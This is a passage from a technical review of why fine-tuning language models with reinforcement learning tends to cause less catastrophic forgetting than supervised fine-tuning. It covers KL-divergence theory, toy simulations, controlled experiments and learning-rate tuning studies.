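| Total variation between the output distributions | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between the output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |
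| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

Both directions of KL divergence predict forgetting well, with little difference between them. KL and measures of how far the weights moved differ more in how well they predict forgetting. These weight measures are also relevant to diagnostic work on language models.

KL and forgetting might be correlated without one causing the other, since a high learning rate could increase both. The oracle labels are a better test because they change the training target directly. SFT on these labels retained more of the clothing task than GRPO did and had the best trade-off of any method, so on-policy sampling isn't necessary for retention, at least in this toy model. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that SFT on data from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off, which again suggests that retention depends on the distribution a model learns rather than the algorithm used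 to train it.

They define the oracle as the always-right distribution q with the smallest KL(start ‖ q). Strictly, this quantity is infinite for every candidate, because the starting model gives wrong labels some probability and q gives them none. If one leaves out the wrong labels, which affect every candidate in the same way, the minimizer is again the filtered starting model. The oracle labels are then samples from the starting model with the wrong ones removed, which are the same labels Self-SFT would use.

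### Why would a change on the new task damage an old one?

Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on parity images but forgetting on clothing images. They say they have no mechanistic explanation for why the first should predict the second.

There is a proven link when both measurements use the old task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, bound the change in average reward on an old task by

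R · √(H · D / 2)

Here R is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of a response, and D is the average KL(old ‖ new) per token, measured on old prompts and text that the old model wrote. With R = 1, H = 100 and D = 0.0002, the success rate can change by at most 10 percentage points.

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that, for the loss SFT uses, the rise in the model's loss on an old task exactly equals the average KL(old ‖ new) on that task if the old model had fully learned it. This may help explain why KL in this direction was the slightly better predictor in ParityMNIST.

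KL on the new task is only a proxy for these quantities. Luo and colleagues argue that it is reliable only when the two tasks are close. A network that handled digits and clothes with separate weights could change completely on digits and forget nothing about clothes. In ParityMNIST, both tasks share the hidden layers and the ten output labels, so it's unsurprising that the network's outputs on the two tasks change together. Results on language models are less consistent. For example, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that KL rose with forgetting on one dataset but often fell as forgetting increased on another, though it had only six runs per combination of model and task.

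### SFT and RL as opposite directions of KL

Chen and colleagues start from the losses. Let π be the model in training and π* the distribution that the SFT responses come from. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), because its loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of π*, which training can't change.

For RL, they take the usual objective with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model π₀:

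J = E(r) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The best possible policy for this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − E(r)/β + log Z

Multiplying by −β and rearranging then gives

J = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z

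Since Z doesn't depend on π, maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), the reverse direction.

The symbol π* stands for two different targets. In SFT it is the distribution that supplied the data, such as a teacher that always answers C. In RL it is a reweighted copy of the starting model. With the β of 0.05 that Chen and colleagues used, the reweighting multiplies the probability of a correct response relative to an incorrect one by e²⁰, or about 485 million. In the four-answer example, RL's target is therefore almost exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the filtered policy from Lemma 5.1. This difference in targets could explain RL's better retention even if the direction of KL had no effect.

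The derivation also depends on the penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one, and Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference in most of their language-model runs. The reverse-KL argument therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

Forward KL becomes very large if the target gives some outcome a substantial probability and the model gives it almost none, so a model that minimises it tends to spread over all the target's modes (the peaks of its distribution), which is called mode-covering behaviour. Reverse KL penalises a model for putting probability where the target has little, but it can be fairly small if the model fits one mode and ignores the rest, which is called mode-seeking behaviour.

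Chen and colleagues' language models forgot less with RL, although from this reasoning one would expect RL to forget more, by abandoning old modes for a new one. To find out why, Chen and colleagues ran simulations with bell curves. Their target puts 75% of its probability on an "old" peak at −3, representing prior knowledge, and 25% on a "new" peak at 3.5, representing the task to learn. The forward-KL runs train on samples from the new peak, and the reverse-KL runs train on samples from the model itself. Gain is the increase in the model's overlap with the new peak, and drop is the decrease in its overlap with the old one. Training stops at a gain of 0.9 or after 1,000 updates.

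In one experiment, the model is a single bell curve that starts at −3.2, close to the old peak. Forward KL stretches it towards the new peak. When the gain reaches 0.9, the old overlap has dropped by 0.64 with forward KL and by 0.70 with reverse KL. Forward KL, the counterpart of SFT, therefore causes slightly less forgetting, as the usual intuition predicts, but the difference is small and comes from a single set of parameters.

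In another setup, the model has two bell curves. The first starts at −3.5, near the old peak, and the second at 0.5, some way short of the new one. Training can change the position and width of both curves and the share of probability each receives. Training with reverse KL now moves the second curve to the new peak and leaves the first largely intact. Forward KL stretches the second curve and takes probability from the first to cover the new data, which reduces the model's overlap with the old peak by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble this case because they already have many modes.

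The learning rates complicate the comparison. Chen and colleagues tried forward KL at 0.15 and 0.01, but reverse KL only at 0.01. Forward KL forgot the old peak at 0.15, while at 0.01 it retained that peak but failed to learn the new one. This toy result doesn't carry over to every real model, since *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reports SFT runs with gentler settings that learned the new task and kept old abilities.

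In the main simulation, the spare curve started 3 units from its destination. When Chen and colleagues increased the distance to between 4 and 6 units, training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting. The filtering example suggests a similar limit, because a model that is rarely right has to change a lot.

### Does the direction of KL matter, or the data?

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-peak picture into theorems. In the simplest case, the model already has the right shape for both peaks, the peaks do not overlap, and training can change only w, the share of probability on the old one. With SFT on new data alone, the loss is

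log( 1 / (1 − w) )

This is 1.39 at w = 0.75, 0.69 at w = 0.5 and zero at w = 0, so training pushes the old share to zero. This happens even though the model represents the old peak perfectly, because every training example is evidence against that peak.

Reverse KL towards a target that contains both peaks is lowest at the correct share, and it barely disturbs an old peak that is already in the right place. The force on the old peak shrinks roughly as exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at 8.

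The comparison is uneven, though, because the reverse-KL target includes the old behaviour and the SFT data doesn't. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that SFT, which minimises forward KL, also retains the old peak if the data includes it. If 20% of the training examples come from the old peak, the best-fitting model keeps exactly 20% of its probability there.

Reverse KL can fail in practice for the same reason. When the old share is small, a batch of the model's own samples may include none from the old peak, and the update is then computed as if only the new task existed. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan recommend mixing in a few old examples, weighted so that the average update stays the same.

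This picture is also hard to apply to language models because the bell curves have no prompts. A model without prompts produces old behaviour whenever it samples from the old peak, so on-policy training keeps rehearsing that behaviour. But a language model trained on mathematics prompts writes mathematics, and it rehearses its safety refusals or its Python only if they happen to appear in its solutions. ParityMNIST is more realistic in this respect, because the network sees no clothing pictures during fine-tuning and can still forget how to classify them. The Gaussian simulations may better describe what happens to different styles of answer to the same prompt.

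### Three KL quantities

The two accounts use KL for three separate purposes:

- Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem concerns KL(tuned ‖ start), the distance that policy gradient is supposed to keep small.
- Their best predictor of forgetting is KL(start ‖ tuned), with the order reversed.
- Chen and colleagues' derivation concerns the KL between the model and its training target, in one order for SFT and the other for RL.

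The theorem therefore doesn't show that RL minimises the best predictor of forgetting. The two orders often agree, but they can rank the same models differently, as three possible outcomes of the four-answer example show:

| Model after training | Wrong | A | B | C | KL(tuned ‖ start) | KL(start ‖ tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, 99% right | 0.01 | 0.594 | 0.297 | 0.099 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
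| Filtered, 99.99% right | 0.0001 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| Near-copy of the "always C" teacher | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 2.78 | 3.23 |

Both filtered models are far closer to the start than the copy is by the theorem's measure. But the more accurate filtered model is the furthest of the three by the predictor's measure, KL(start ‖ tuned), only because it has almost eliminated an answer that used to be common. That answer was wrong, so losing it is hardly a loss of ability, but KL(start ‖ tuned) penalizes dropping a common answer whether it was right or wrong. This may matter little in ParityMNIST, because the starting network could already do the task to some extent and all the methods had to remove the same wrong labels.

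### From ten labels to whole responses

With a finite list of outputs, a researcher can identify every right answer, compute the nearest policy that is always right, and train towards it. Experiments on ParityMNIST used this approach to show that training on well-chosen fixed labels can preserve more than RL does. The simulations can also disprove general claims, such as that mode-seeking always causes more forgetting. They can't show how large these effects are in a language model.

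There are far too many possible responses of several hundred tokens to list, so on-policy training can reinforce only the right responses that it happens to sample. If a good solution has probability 0.0001 and GRPO samples 64 responses, the chance of sampling that solution at least once is about 0.6%. The theorem compares all policies that are always right, but it doesn't address the difficulty of finding them.

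SFT on filtered samples is also harder with language models than with ParityMNIST, which has only ten labels and where images of similar digits can together show the network the proportions it should keep. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT uses the same recipe on language models, with five sampled responses per prompt. It forgot heavily, although the toy result implies that it should have retained more than RL. In one run with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it finished at a KL divergence of 52 from the starting model, against 2.6 for GRPO. A likely reason is sampling error, which is large with so few responses per prompt and which Thinking Machines tentatively blamed for a similar result. RL partly avoids this error by drawing new samples at every step. Learning rates may also contribute.

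## Controlled experiments: forgetting after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The simplest experiments on language models train copies of the same model with either SFT or RL, then compare what the copies have forgotten when they have improved by similar amounts on the new task. Other experiments change one component of RL at a time to find out which one protects the model's earlier abilities.

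### Forgetting at similar gains

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. SFT and RL used the same prompts. For the SFT answers to the mathematics problems, they sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, and kept one that reached the right answer. They found such a solution for 96% of the problems. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. The RL runs used GRPO without a KL penalty.

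The SFT runs used five learning rates, two schedules, four batch sizes, and one or two epochs. The RL runs used five learning rates and either one or two updates on each batch of rollouts. A curve was then fitted through the models within two percentage points of the best trade-off between performance on the new task and on six older benchmarks.

With RL, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT they fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a marked drop in the older scores. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their older abilities at modest gains but lost them quickly at higher ones. The same pattern appeared when a 7-billion-parameter model controlling a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

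Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry SFT runs with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. These larger models started with better general abilities but still lost some of them in reaching high accuracy. The researchers repeated only SFT at these sizes, so the runs don't show whether RL's advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

Chen and colleagues used one main recipe for each model instead of trying many training settings, but they covered more models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model to follow explicit instructions (IFEval), answer exam-style general knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve the Countdown number puzzle, then tested it on the other two tasks, a set of harder mathematics problems and two safety datasets. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points, for the two larger models.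 REINFORCE is a simpler RL method than GRPO.

| Model | New task | SFT gain / drop | REINFORCE gain / drop | GRPO gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
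| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO forgot less than SFT in every row, but the two methods' gains are not always comparable. On IFEval, SFT gained about seven points more than GRPO with both models, so some of its extra forgetting may come from learning more. On Countdown, GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT and lost nothing. Qwen's MMLU runs are the closest to a matched comparison, where the gains differ by one point and the drops differ by more than 14.

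Chen and colleagues also tested open-ended conversation with AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's. The Llama model started with a win rate of 41.6%. SFT on instruction following, MMLU and Countdown reduced it to 23.5%, 11.6% and 0%. After RL, it stayed between 41% and 43%.

A model with a win rate of zero probably still retains some of what it knew about conversation. Training on thousands of number puzzles may have taught it to answer every prompt as if it were a number puzzle. Shenfeld and colleagues checked whether the damage extended beyond the form of the answers. They ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through the starting model and the fine-tuned ones, and compared which paragraphs each model represented internally as similar. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities as in the starting model, the RL model scored 0.94 and an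 SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. A change in answer format alone would be unlikely to lower the score that much, so SFT seems to have altered how the model processes text in general.

### Which part of RL protects old abilities?

To separate two of the differences between GRPO and SFT, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from incorrect responses |
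|---|---|---|
| The current model writes the responses | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models write the responses | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. If RL's advantage came from making wrong answers less likely, GRPO and SimPO should have forgotten less than the other two. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which train on the model's own responses, also reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. This is good evidence that negative examples aren't the main cause, though it comes from one task and one model. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of on-policy sampling, because the two pairs of methods differ both in who wrote the responses and in how often new ones arrive.

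Chen and colleagues also tested GRPO without its KL penalty and found a similar trade-off between gain and drop for all models and tasks except the Llama models on IFEval. In another test, they replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, which multiplies each response's gradient by its reward instead of by an advantage. With rewards of 1 and 0, this is close to 1–0 Reinforce.

REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO, which could by itself explain some of its low forgetting. Smaller gains can't explain the difference from SFT for the Qwen model on Countdown, where REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT (11.9 points against 10.4) and showed no forgetting, while SFT lost 29.2 points. The Llama model on IFEval lost 7.7 points with REINFORCE, more than twice its loss with GRPO, and gained slightly less. The advantage estimate may therefore reduce forgetting somewhat in this case, but most of the difference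 from SFT remains without it.

### A rival explanation: selective updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute the difference in forgetting to which prompts RL learns from. When every response in a GRPO group receives the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt produces no reward-driven update. This happens on prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. SFT pushes the model towards the given answer in both cases.

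Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence. They measured forgetting as the average difference between a task's final accuracy and its best accuracy during the sequence. It was −10.4 points for SFT and −2.3 for GRPO. On the first task, science questions, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. A text-only repeat with school mathematics and medical exam questions gave −8.7 or −10.4 for SFT, depending on the order of the tasks, and −1.2 or −1.8 for GRPO.

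Like Chen and colleagues, Lai and colleagues found that the KL penalty wasn't essential. Final average accuracy was 60.0% with it and 59.5% without it. But removing it made the later stages of training unstable, and they had to restart several times from earlier checkpoints. Removing the penalty also lowered the score on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, from 88.5% to 74.2% when the model reasoned before answering. Training without written reasoning left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 59.4%.

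The results for REINFORCE and 1–0 Reinforce count against any explanation that relies on GRPO's advantage formula. They don't rule out selective updates as an explanation, because a model trained with either method also learns nothing from a prompt if all its responses are wrong. Self-SFT is a better test of that idea. It also skips every prompt for which the starting model found no correct answer, yet models trained with it still forgot heavily in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so skipping the hardest prompts is not enough to prevent forgetting.

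Lai and colleagues' filtering experiment also doesn't fully fit their explanation. Before training on each task, they removed prompts on which a few rollouts had earned almost no reward. Forgetting worsened from −2.3 to −4.5 points, though it remained well below SFT's. If those prompts contributed nothing to GRPO, removing them should have made little difference. One possible reason is that some of them would have become solvable later in training. Lai and colleagues describe their explanation as empirically motivated, not formally proven, and say that nobody has directly measured how updates on one task interfere with another.

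The other half of their idea, that RL stops changing the model where its behaviour is already good, overlaps with the on-policy account more than it competes with it. If a model always answers a prompt correctly, training on its own fresh samples gives an average update of zero, even without an advantage estimate, because the samples come from the model's current distribution. Training on a fixed answer from another model keeps shifting it towards different wording.

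### How fresh do the samples have to be?

Self-SFT separates authorship from freshness, since the model writes the training text but never updates it. For their two smallest models, Chen and colleagues report these drops on the other tasks, in percentage points:

| Model | New task | Self-SFT | SFT on the 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
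| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

Self-SFT forgot less than ordinary SFT on IFEval, but slightly more on MMLU. Simply having written the text itself did not protect the model.

Iterative-SFT, which uses fresh samples in each epoch, did much better. Chen and colleagues ran it with the two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU until it matched SFT's accuracy on the new task. It reached similar or higher accuracy with little or no more forgetting than GRPO. Iterative-SFT uses the ordinary SFT loss, so a model can learn under that loss without much forgetting. In practice, sampling once per epoch is also easier to organise than sampling at every step.

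However, Iterative-SFT differs from Self-SFT both in using data that follows the current model more closely and in training on more distinct responses, which reduces the sampling error that comes with Self-SFT's small fixed set. One could separate the two effects by giving Self-SFT as many distinct responses as Iterative-SFT, all from the starting model, but Chen and colleagues report no such run.

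SFT on responses the model had written over the course of a GRPO run produced slightly smaller gains than GRPO itself and slightly more forgetting. These responses are off-policy for the starting model, but training on them preserved old abilities far better than Self-SFT did.

### Jigsaw puzzles: the same loss with different authors

In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept the SFT loss and settings fixed and changed only the training text. They wanted a task the starting models could not do at all, so they cut photographs into nine shuffled tiles and asked Qwen2.5-VL models to put the tiles in order. Neither the starting models nor GPT-4o solved any of the test puzzles.

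GRPO could still learn the task because the reward gave partial credit for each tile in the right place. If only complete solutions had earned credit, a model guessing at random would have been rewarded about once in 363,000 attempts. Even with partial credit, RL needed 27,360 training steps. Zhang and colleagues then trained the starting model with SFT on three kinds of answer: the bare solution, the solution with reasoning by GPT-4o, and correct rollouts from the RL-trained model. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent. RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate a described object, DocVQA whether it can read documents, and MMMU whether it can answer college-level questions with images.

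| Training | Steps | Jigsaws | RefCOCO | DocVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| SFT on bare solutions | 400 | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 22.4 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning | 4,100 | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 46.1 |
| SFT on the RL model's rollouts | 3,000 | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 48.8 |

The models learned the jigsaw puzzle about equally well with all four training methods, but forgot very different amounts. Part of the loss from training on bare solutions was a change in answer format. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model trained this way to locate an object, it often replied with a list of numbers, as in the jigsaw task, instead of the structured coordinates it used to give.

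SFT on the RL model's answers with reasoning caused much less forgetting than SFT on GPT-4o's. The difference seems to come from how close the text is to what the starting model would write, not from whether the reasoning leads to the answer. GPT-4o cannot solve such puzzles, and Zhang and colleagues showed it each solution and asked for reasoning to go with it, so the quality of its reasoning could have been a factor. But they also took reasoning from a model after a single epoch of RL, when it solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, and attached the correct solutions. SFT on this text taught the task and preserved old abilities about as well as SFT on the fully trained model's rollouts.

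Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with text-only Qwen2.5 models and competition-style mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 17.2 points with GRPO, 12.9 with SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning and 21.3 with SFT on the RL model's rollouts. Its instruction-following score fell by 0.1, 16.2 and 0.6 points, respectively. The model gained more from SFT on a fixed dataset of RL rollouts than from RL itself, and forgot hardly anything, but producing that dataset required running RL first.

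Their explanation starts from the fact that influence between two pieces of text runs both ways. Let u be a training example and v some text that represents an old ability. A small SFT step of size η on u changes the parameters by η · ∇log π(u), so the log-probability of v changes by approximately

η · ∇log π(v) · ∇log π(u)

Because the product is the same in either order, if learning v would make u more probable, learning u will make v more probable too. The RL model's rollouts are more predictable under the starting model than GPT-4o's reasoning, as their lower perplexity shows. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the training behind the old abilities also made text like the rollouts more probable, so training further on such text should do those abilities little harm.

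The symmetry holds for any small step, but the conclusion needs a further assumption, because low perplexity shows only that the model's previous training as a whole made the text probable. It does not show that the particular abilities under test did so. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the interference between new and old text. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimate was generally smaller for GPT-4o's reasoning than for the RL model's rollouts, although GPT-4o's reasoning caused more forgetting.

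### Does KL divergence predict forgetting in language models?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL(start ‖ tuned) on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in language models, compared with 96% in ParityMNIST. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the same KL divergence and the drop in other abilities was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop on every task. Within SFT, KL divergence predicted the drop less well. The small Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, but a KL of 25.0 and a drop of only 3.0 points after Self-SFT on IFEval.

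Comparing KL values across tasks may be part of the problem. On Countdown they reach 1,255, which suggests that they are sums over all the tokens in a response and so depend on its length. But KL also ranks the methods wrongly within MMLU, where SFT on the larger model's answers moved both small models further than Self-SFT did, yet caused less forgetting.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and RL. The RL model had a larger KL divergence from the starting model on older tasks than the SFT model did, but it kept more of its earlier skills. They also identified the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the starting model relied on for chemistry questions. The RL model still used about 68% of them, and the SFT model about 52%. The RL run started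 from the SFT model, so the experiment tests adding RL after SFT, and it covers only one model.

KL on the new task therefore seems to be a useful warning sign of forgetting, especially when comparing on-policy with off-policy runs, but it does not seem to predict forgetting as consistently as the toy results suggested.

### RL forgets too on some tasks

GRPO's near-zero performance drops depend on the tasks. Luo and colleagues point out that Lai and colleagues used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so its pretraining data may have included them, and that Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used a single narrow task. Luo and colleagues assembled five more recent visual tasks, including navigation, geometry and financial charts, and trained Qwen3-VL-4B on them in sequence.

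RL forgot less than SFT but was not immune to forgetting. Between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence, average accuracy on the trained tasks fell from 62.8% to 40.3% with SFT, from 59.3% to 48.5% with GRPO, and from 70.1% to 55.9% with GSPO, a related RL method that learned more. Average scores on outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 44.9% with SFT, 53.1% with GRPO and 50.9% with GSPO.

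Forgetting has been milder in text-only models. *Retaining by Doing* reports few drops of more than two points after GRPO, and *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a negligible loss of instruction-following in a family of reasoning models after further RL. Most of these experiments trained a model on one new task. A model in long-term use might go through many rounds of training, as in Luo and colleagues' sequence, and small losses could add up.

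A method can also appear to forget less because it learned less in the first place. In Lai and colleagues' sequence, accuracy on questions about medical images started at 21.8% and ended at 62.2% with SFT but only 41.3% with GRPO. GRPO had the higher average over all seven tasks, so this doesn't overturn their result, but it had learned less on the medical task, which left less for later training to erase.

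### What still differs between the runs

Even the better comparisons of SFT with RL change several things besides the source of the text, including the number of different responses to each prompt. In Shenfeld and colleagues' mathematics runs, GRPO sampled 64 responses to each prompt, while SFT used a single solution by DeepSeek R1. A model learns from varied responses that a prompt has many acceptable answers, whereas training on one response, especially over two epochs, teaches it a particular wording.

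SFT results also depend partly on the teacher that wrote the training answers. SFT showed its steepest trade-off in mathematics, which was also the task with DeepSeek R1 as the teacher. R1 writes long chains of reasoning, unlike the usual style of a small instruction-following model, so the steep trade-off might reflect the subject, the teacher or both. In the jigsaw study, changing only the SFT answers raised the RefCOCO score from 33% to 81%.

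Differences in update size also complicate these comparisons. Lai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for RL, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* argues that studies reporting an advantage for on-policy methods need to tune every method for retention as well as gain. Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates, but equal learning rates do not guarantee that the weights move equally far. RL's updates come from noisy samples and partly cancel out, and some groups of rollouts produce no update, whereas SFT repeatedly trains the model towards the same fixed answers.

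These differences could account for much of the raw gap between SFT and RL, but they matter less for the jigsaw study's comparison of three datasets under the same SFT settings. That comparison supports the claim that training on text close to the model's own causes less forgetting, even when the text is fixed in advance. This is narrower than the claim that on-policy data prevents forgetting.

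## Tuning studies: how much forgetting depends on the learning rate

The learning rate scales each update to a model's parameters. At a rate of zero the model neither learns nor forgets, and at a high rate each batch of examples changes the parameters a lot. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach argued that much of the forgetting other researchers had blamed on off-policy data came from the training settings, above all from high learning rates.

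Their clearest example comes from training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT to choose software tools and fill in the arguments. One set of runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64 examples. A gentler set used 1 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16. The gentler runs scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but 9.27 points higher on the average of six older benchmarks. Instruction-following started at 73% and ended at 70% with the gentler settings and 40% with the harsher ones. Anyone choosing settings by the tool-use score alone would have picked the harsher ones.

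### Rerunning the Llama experiments

Joshi and colleagues also used the data released by Chen and colleagues to rerun four of their comparisons. The first SFT column below shows results with the learning rates from the original training script, and the second shows results with a fifth of those rates and smaller batches. Each cell gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points.

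| Model | New task | SFT, original rate | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

In the fourth comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval, cutting the SFT learning rate to a tenth of its original value reduced the gain from 22.6 to 18.2 points and the drop from 25.9 to 1.6. GRPO gained 21.4 points and lost 2.0.

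Most of the forgetting disappeared in all four cases, although the training text still came from a 70-billion-parameter model. The runs with lower learning rates also learned more on MMLU. With the smaller model, GRPO still forgot less on both tasks and learned more on MMLU.

These reruns show what SFT can do, but they don't compare it with GRPO on equal terms. Joshi and colleagues chose the gentler SFT settings because they limited forgetting, but ran GRPO with only one configuration per comparison. They also left out the Countdown puzzle because the released SFT answers contain no written reasoning. In the original experiments, GRPO's gains exceeded SFT's by the most on Countdown.

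### Choosing settings by gain and retention

The main experiments compare SFT with SDFT, in which a copy of the model that has seen the demonstration scores the model's own text. Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for both methods with the same rule:

joint utility = gain on the new task − average drop in older abilities

Under this rule, a gain of 20 points with a drop of 5 beats a gain of 22 with a drop of 10. The average covers nine categories: code, instruction-following, factuality, general knowledge, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and refusal of harmful requests. SFT had 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and SDFT had 42 combinations because it has an extra setting for how quickly the teacher's parameters follow the student's. Each combination ran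 with three random seeds.

The new tasks were chemistry questions ("science"), tool use, and multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. These are the gains and drops for the selected settings:

| Model | New task | SFT gain / drop | SDFT gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Science | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |
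| Qwen2.5-14B | Science | 26.5 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Tool use | 7.6 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Bar exam | 19.9 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 3.0 |

On science, SDFT learned a little more and forgot a little more, so the two methods had almost the same joint utility. They were also nearly equal on tool use, but the researchers had too few questions to set any aside, so they used the same 97 for selection and reporting. On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and forgot less at both model sizes.

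Even after tuning, SDFT improved the 7-billion-parameter model's bar-exam score more than SFT did when losses on other tasks were limited to three points. The best SDFT setting gained 18.5 points, and the best SFT setting gained 7.3. SFT could learn the bar-exam task well only at learning rates that harmed performance on other tasks. Its mathematics score fell by 19 points, compared with 2 for SDFT, while instruction-following fell by about 23 points with either method. Many of the test questions are rewordings of training questions, so the gains partly measure recall.

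The averages also hide large changes in individual abilities. SFT's average drop of 1.4 points on science includes a 9-point loss in instruction-following and a 6-point gain in code. SDFT lost nearly 16 points in instruction-following on the same task. A developer who needs to protect one ability would have to set a separate limit for it, because under the joint rule, a gain in one ability can offset a loss in another.

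Choosing the learning rate for accuracy alone would have increased forgetting with both methods. On science, it would have raised SFT's accuracy gain by 2.2 points and its retention drop by 7.1. On the bar exam, it would have raised SDFT's accuracy gain by 0.1 points and its retention drop by 3.1. SDFT therefore needs retention tests too, although its forgetting grew more slowly as the learning rate rose.

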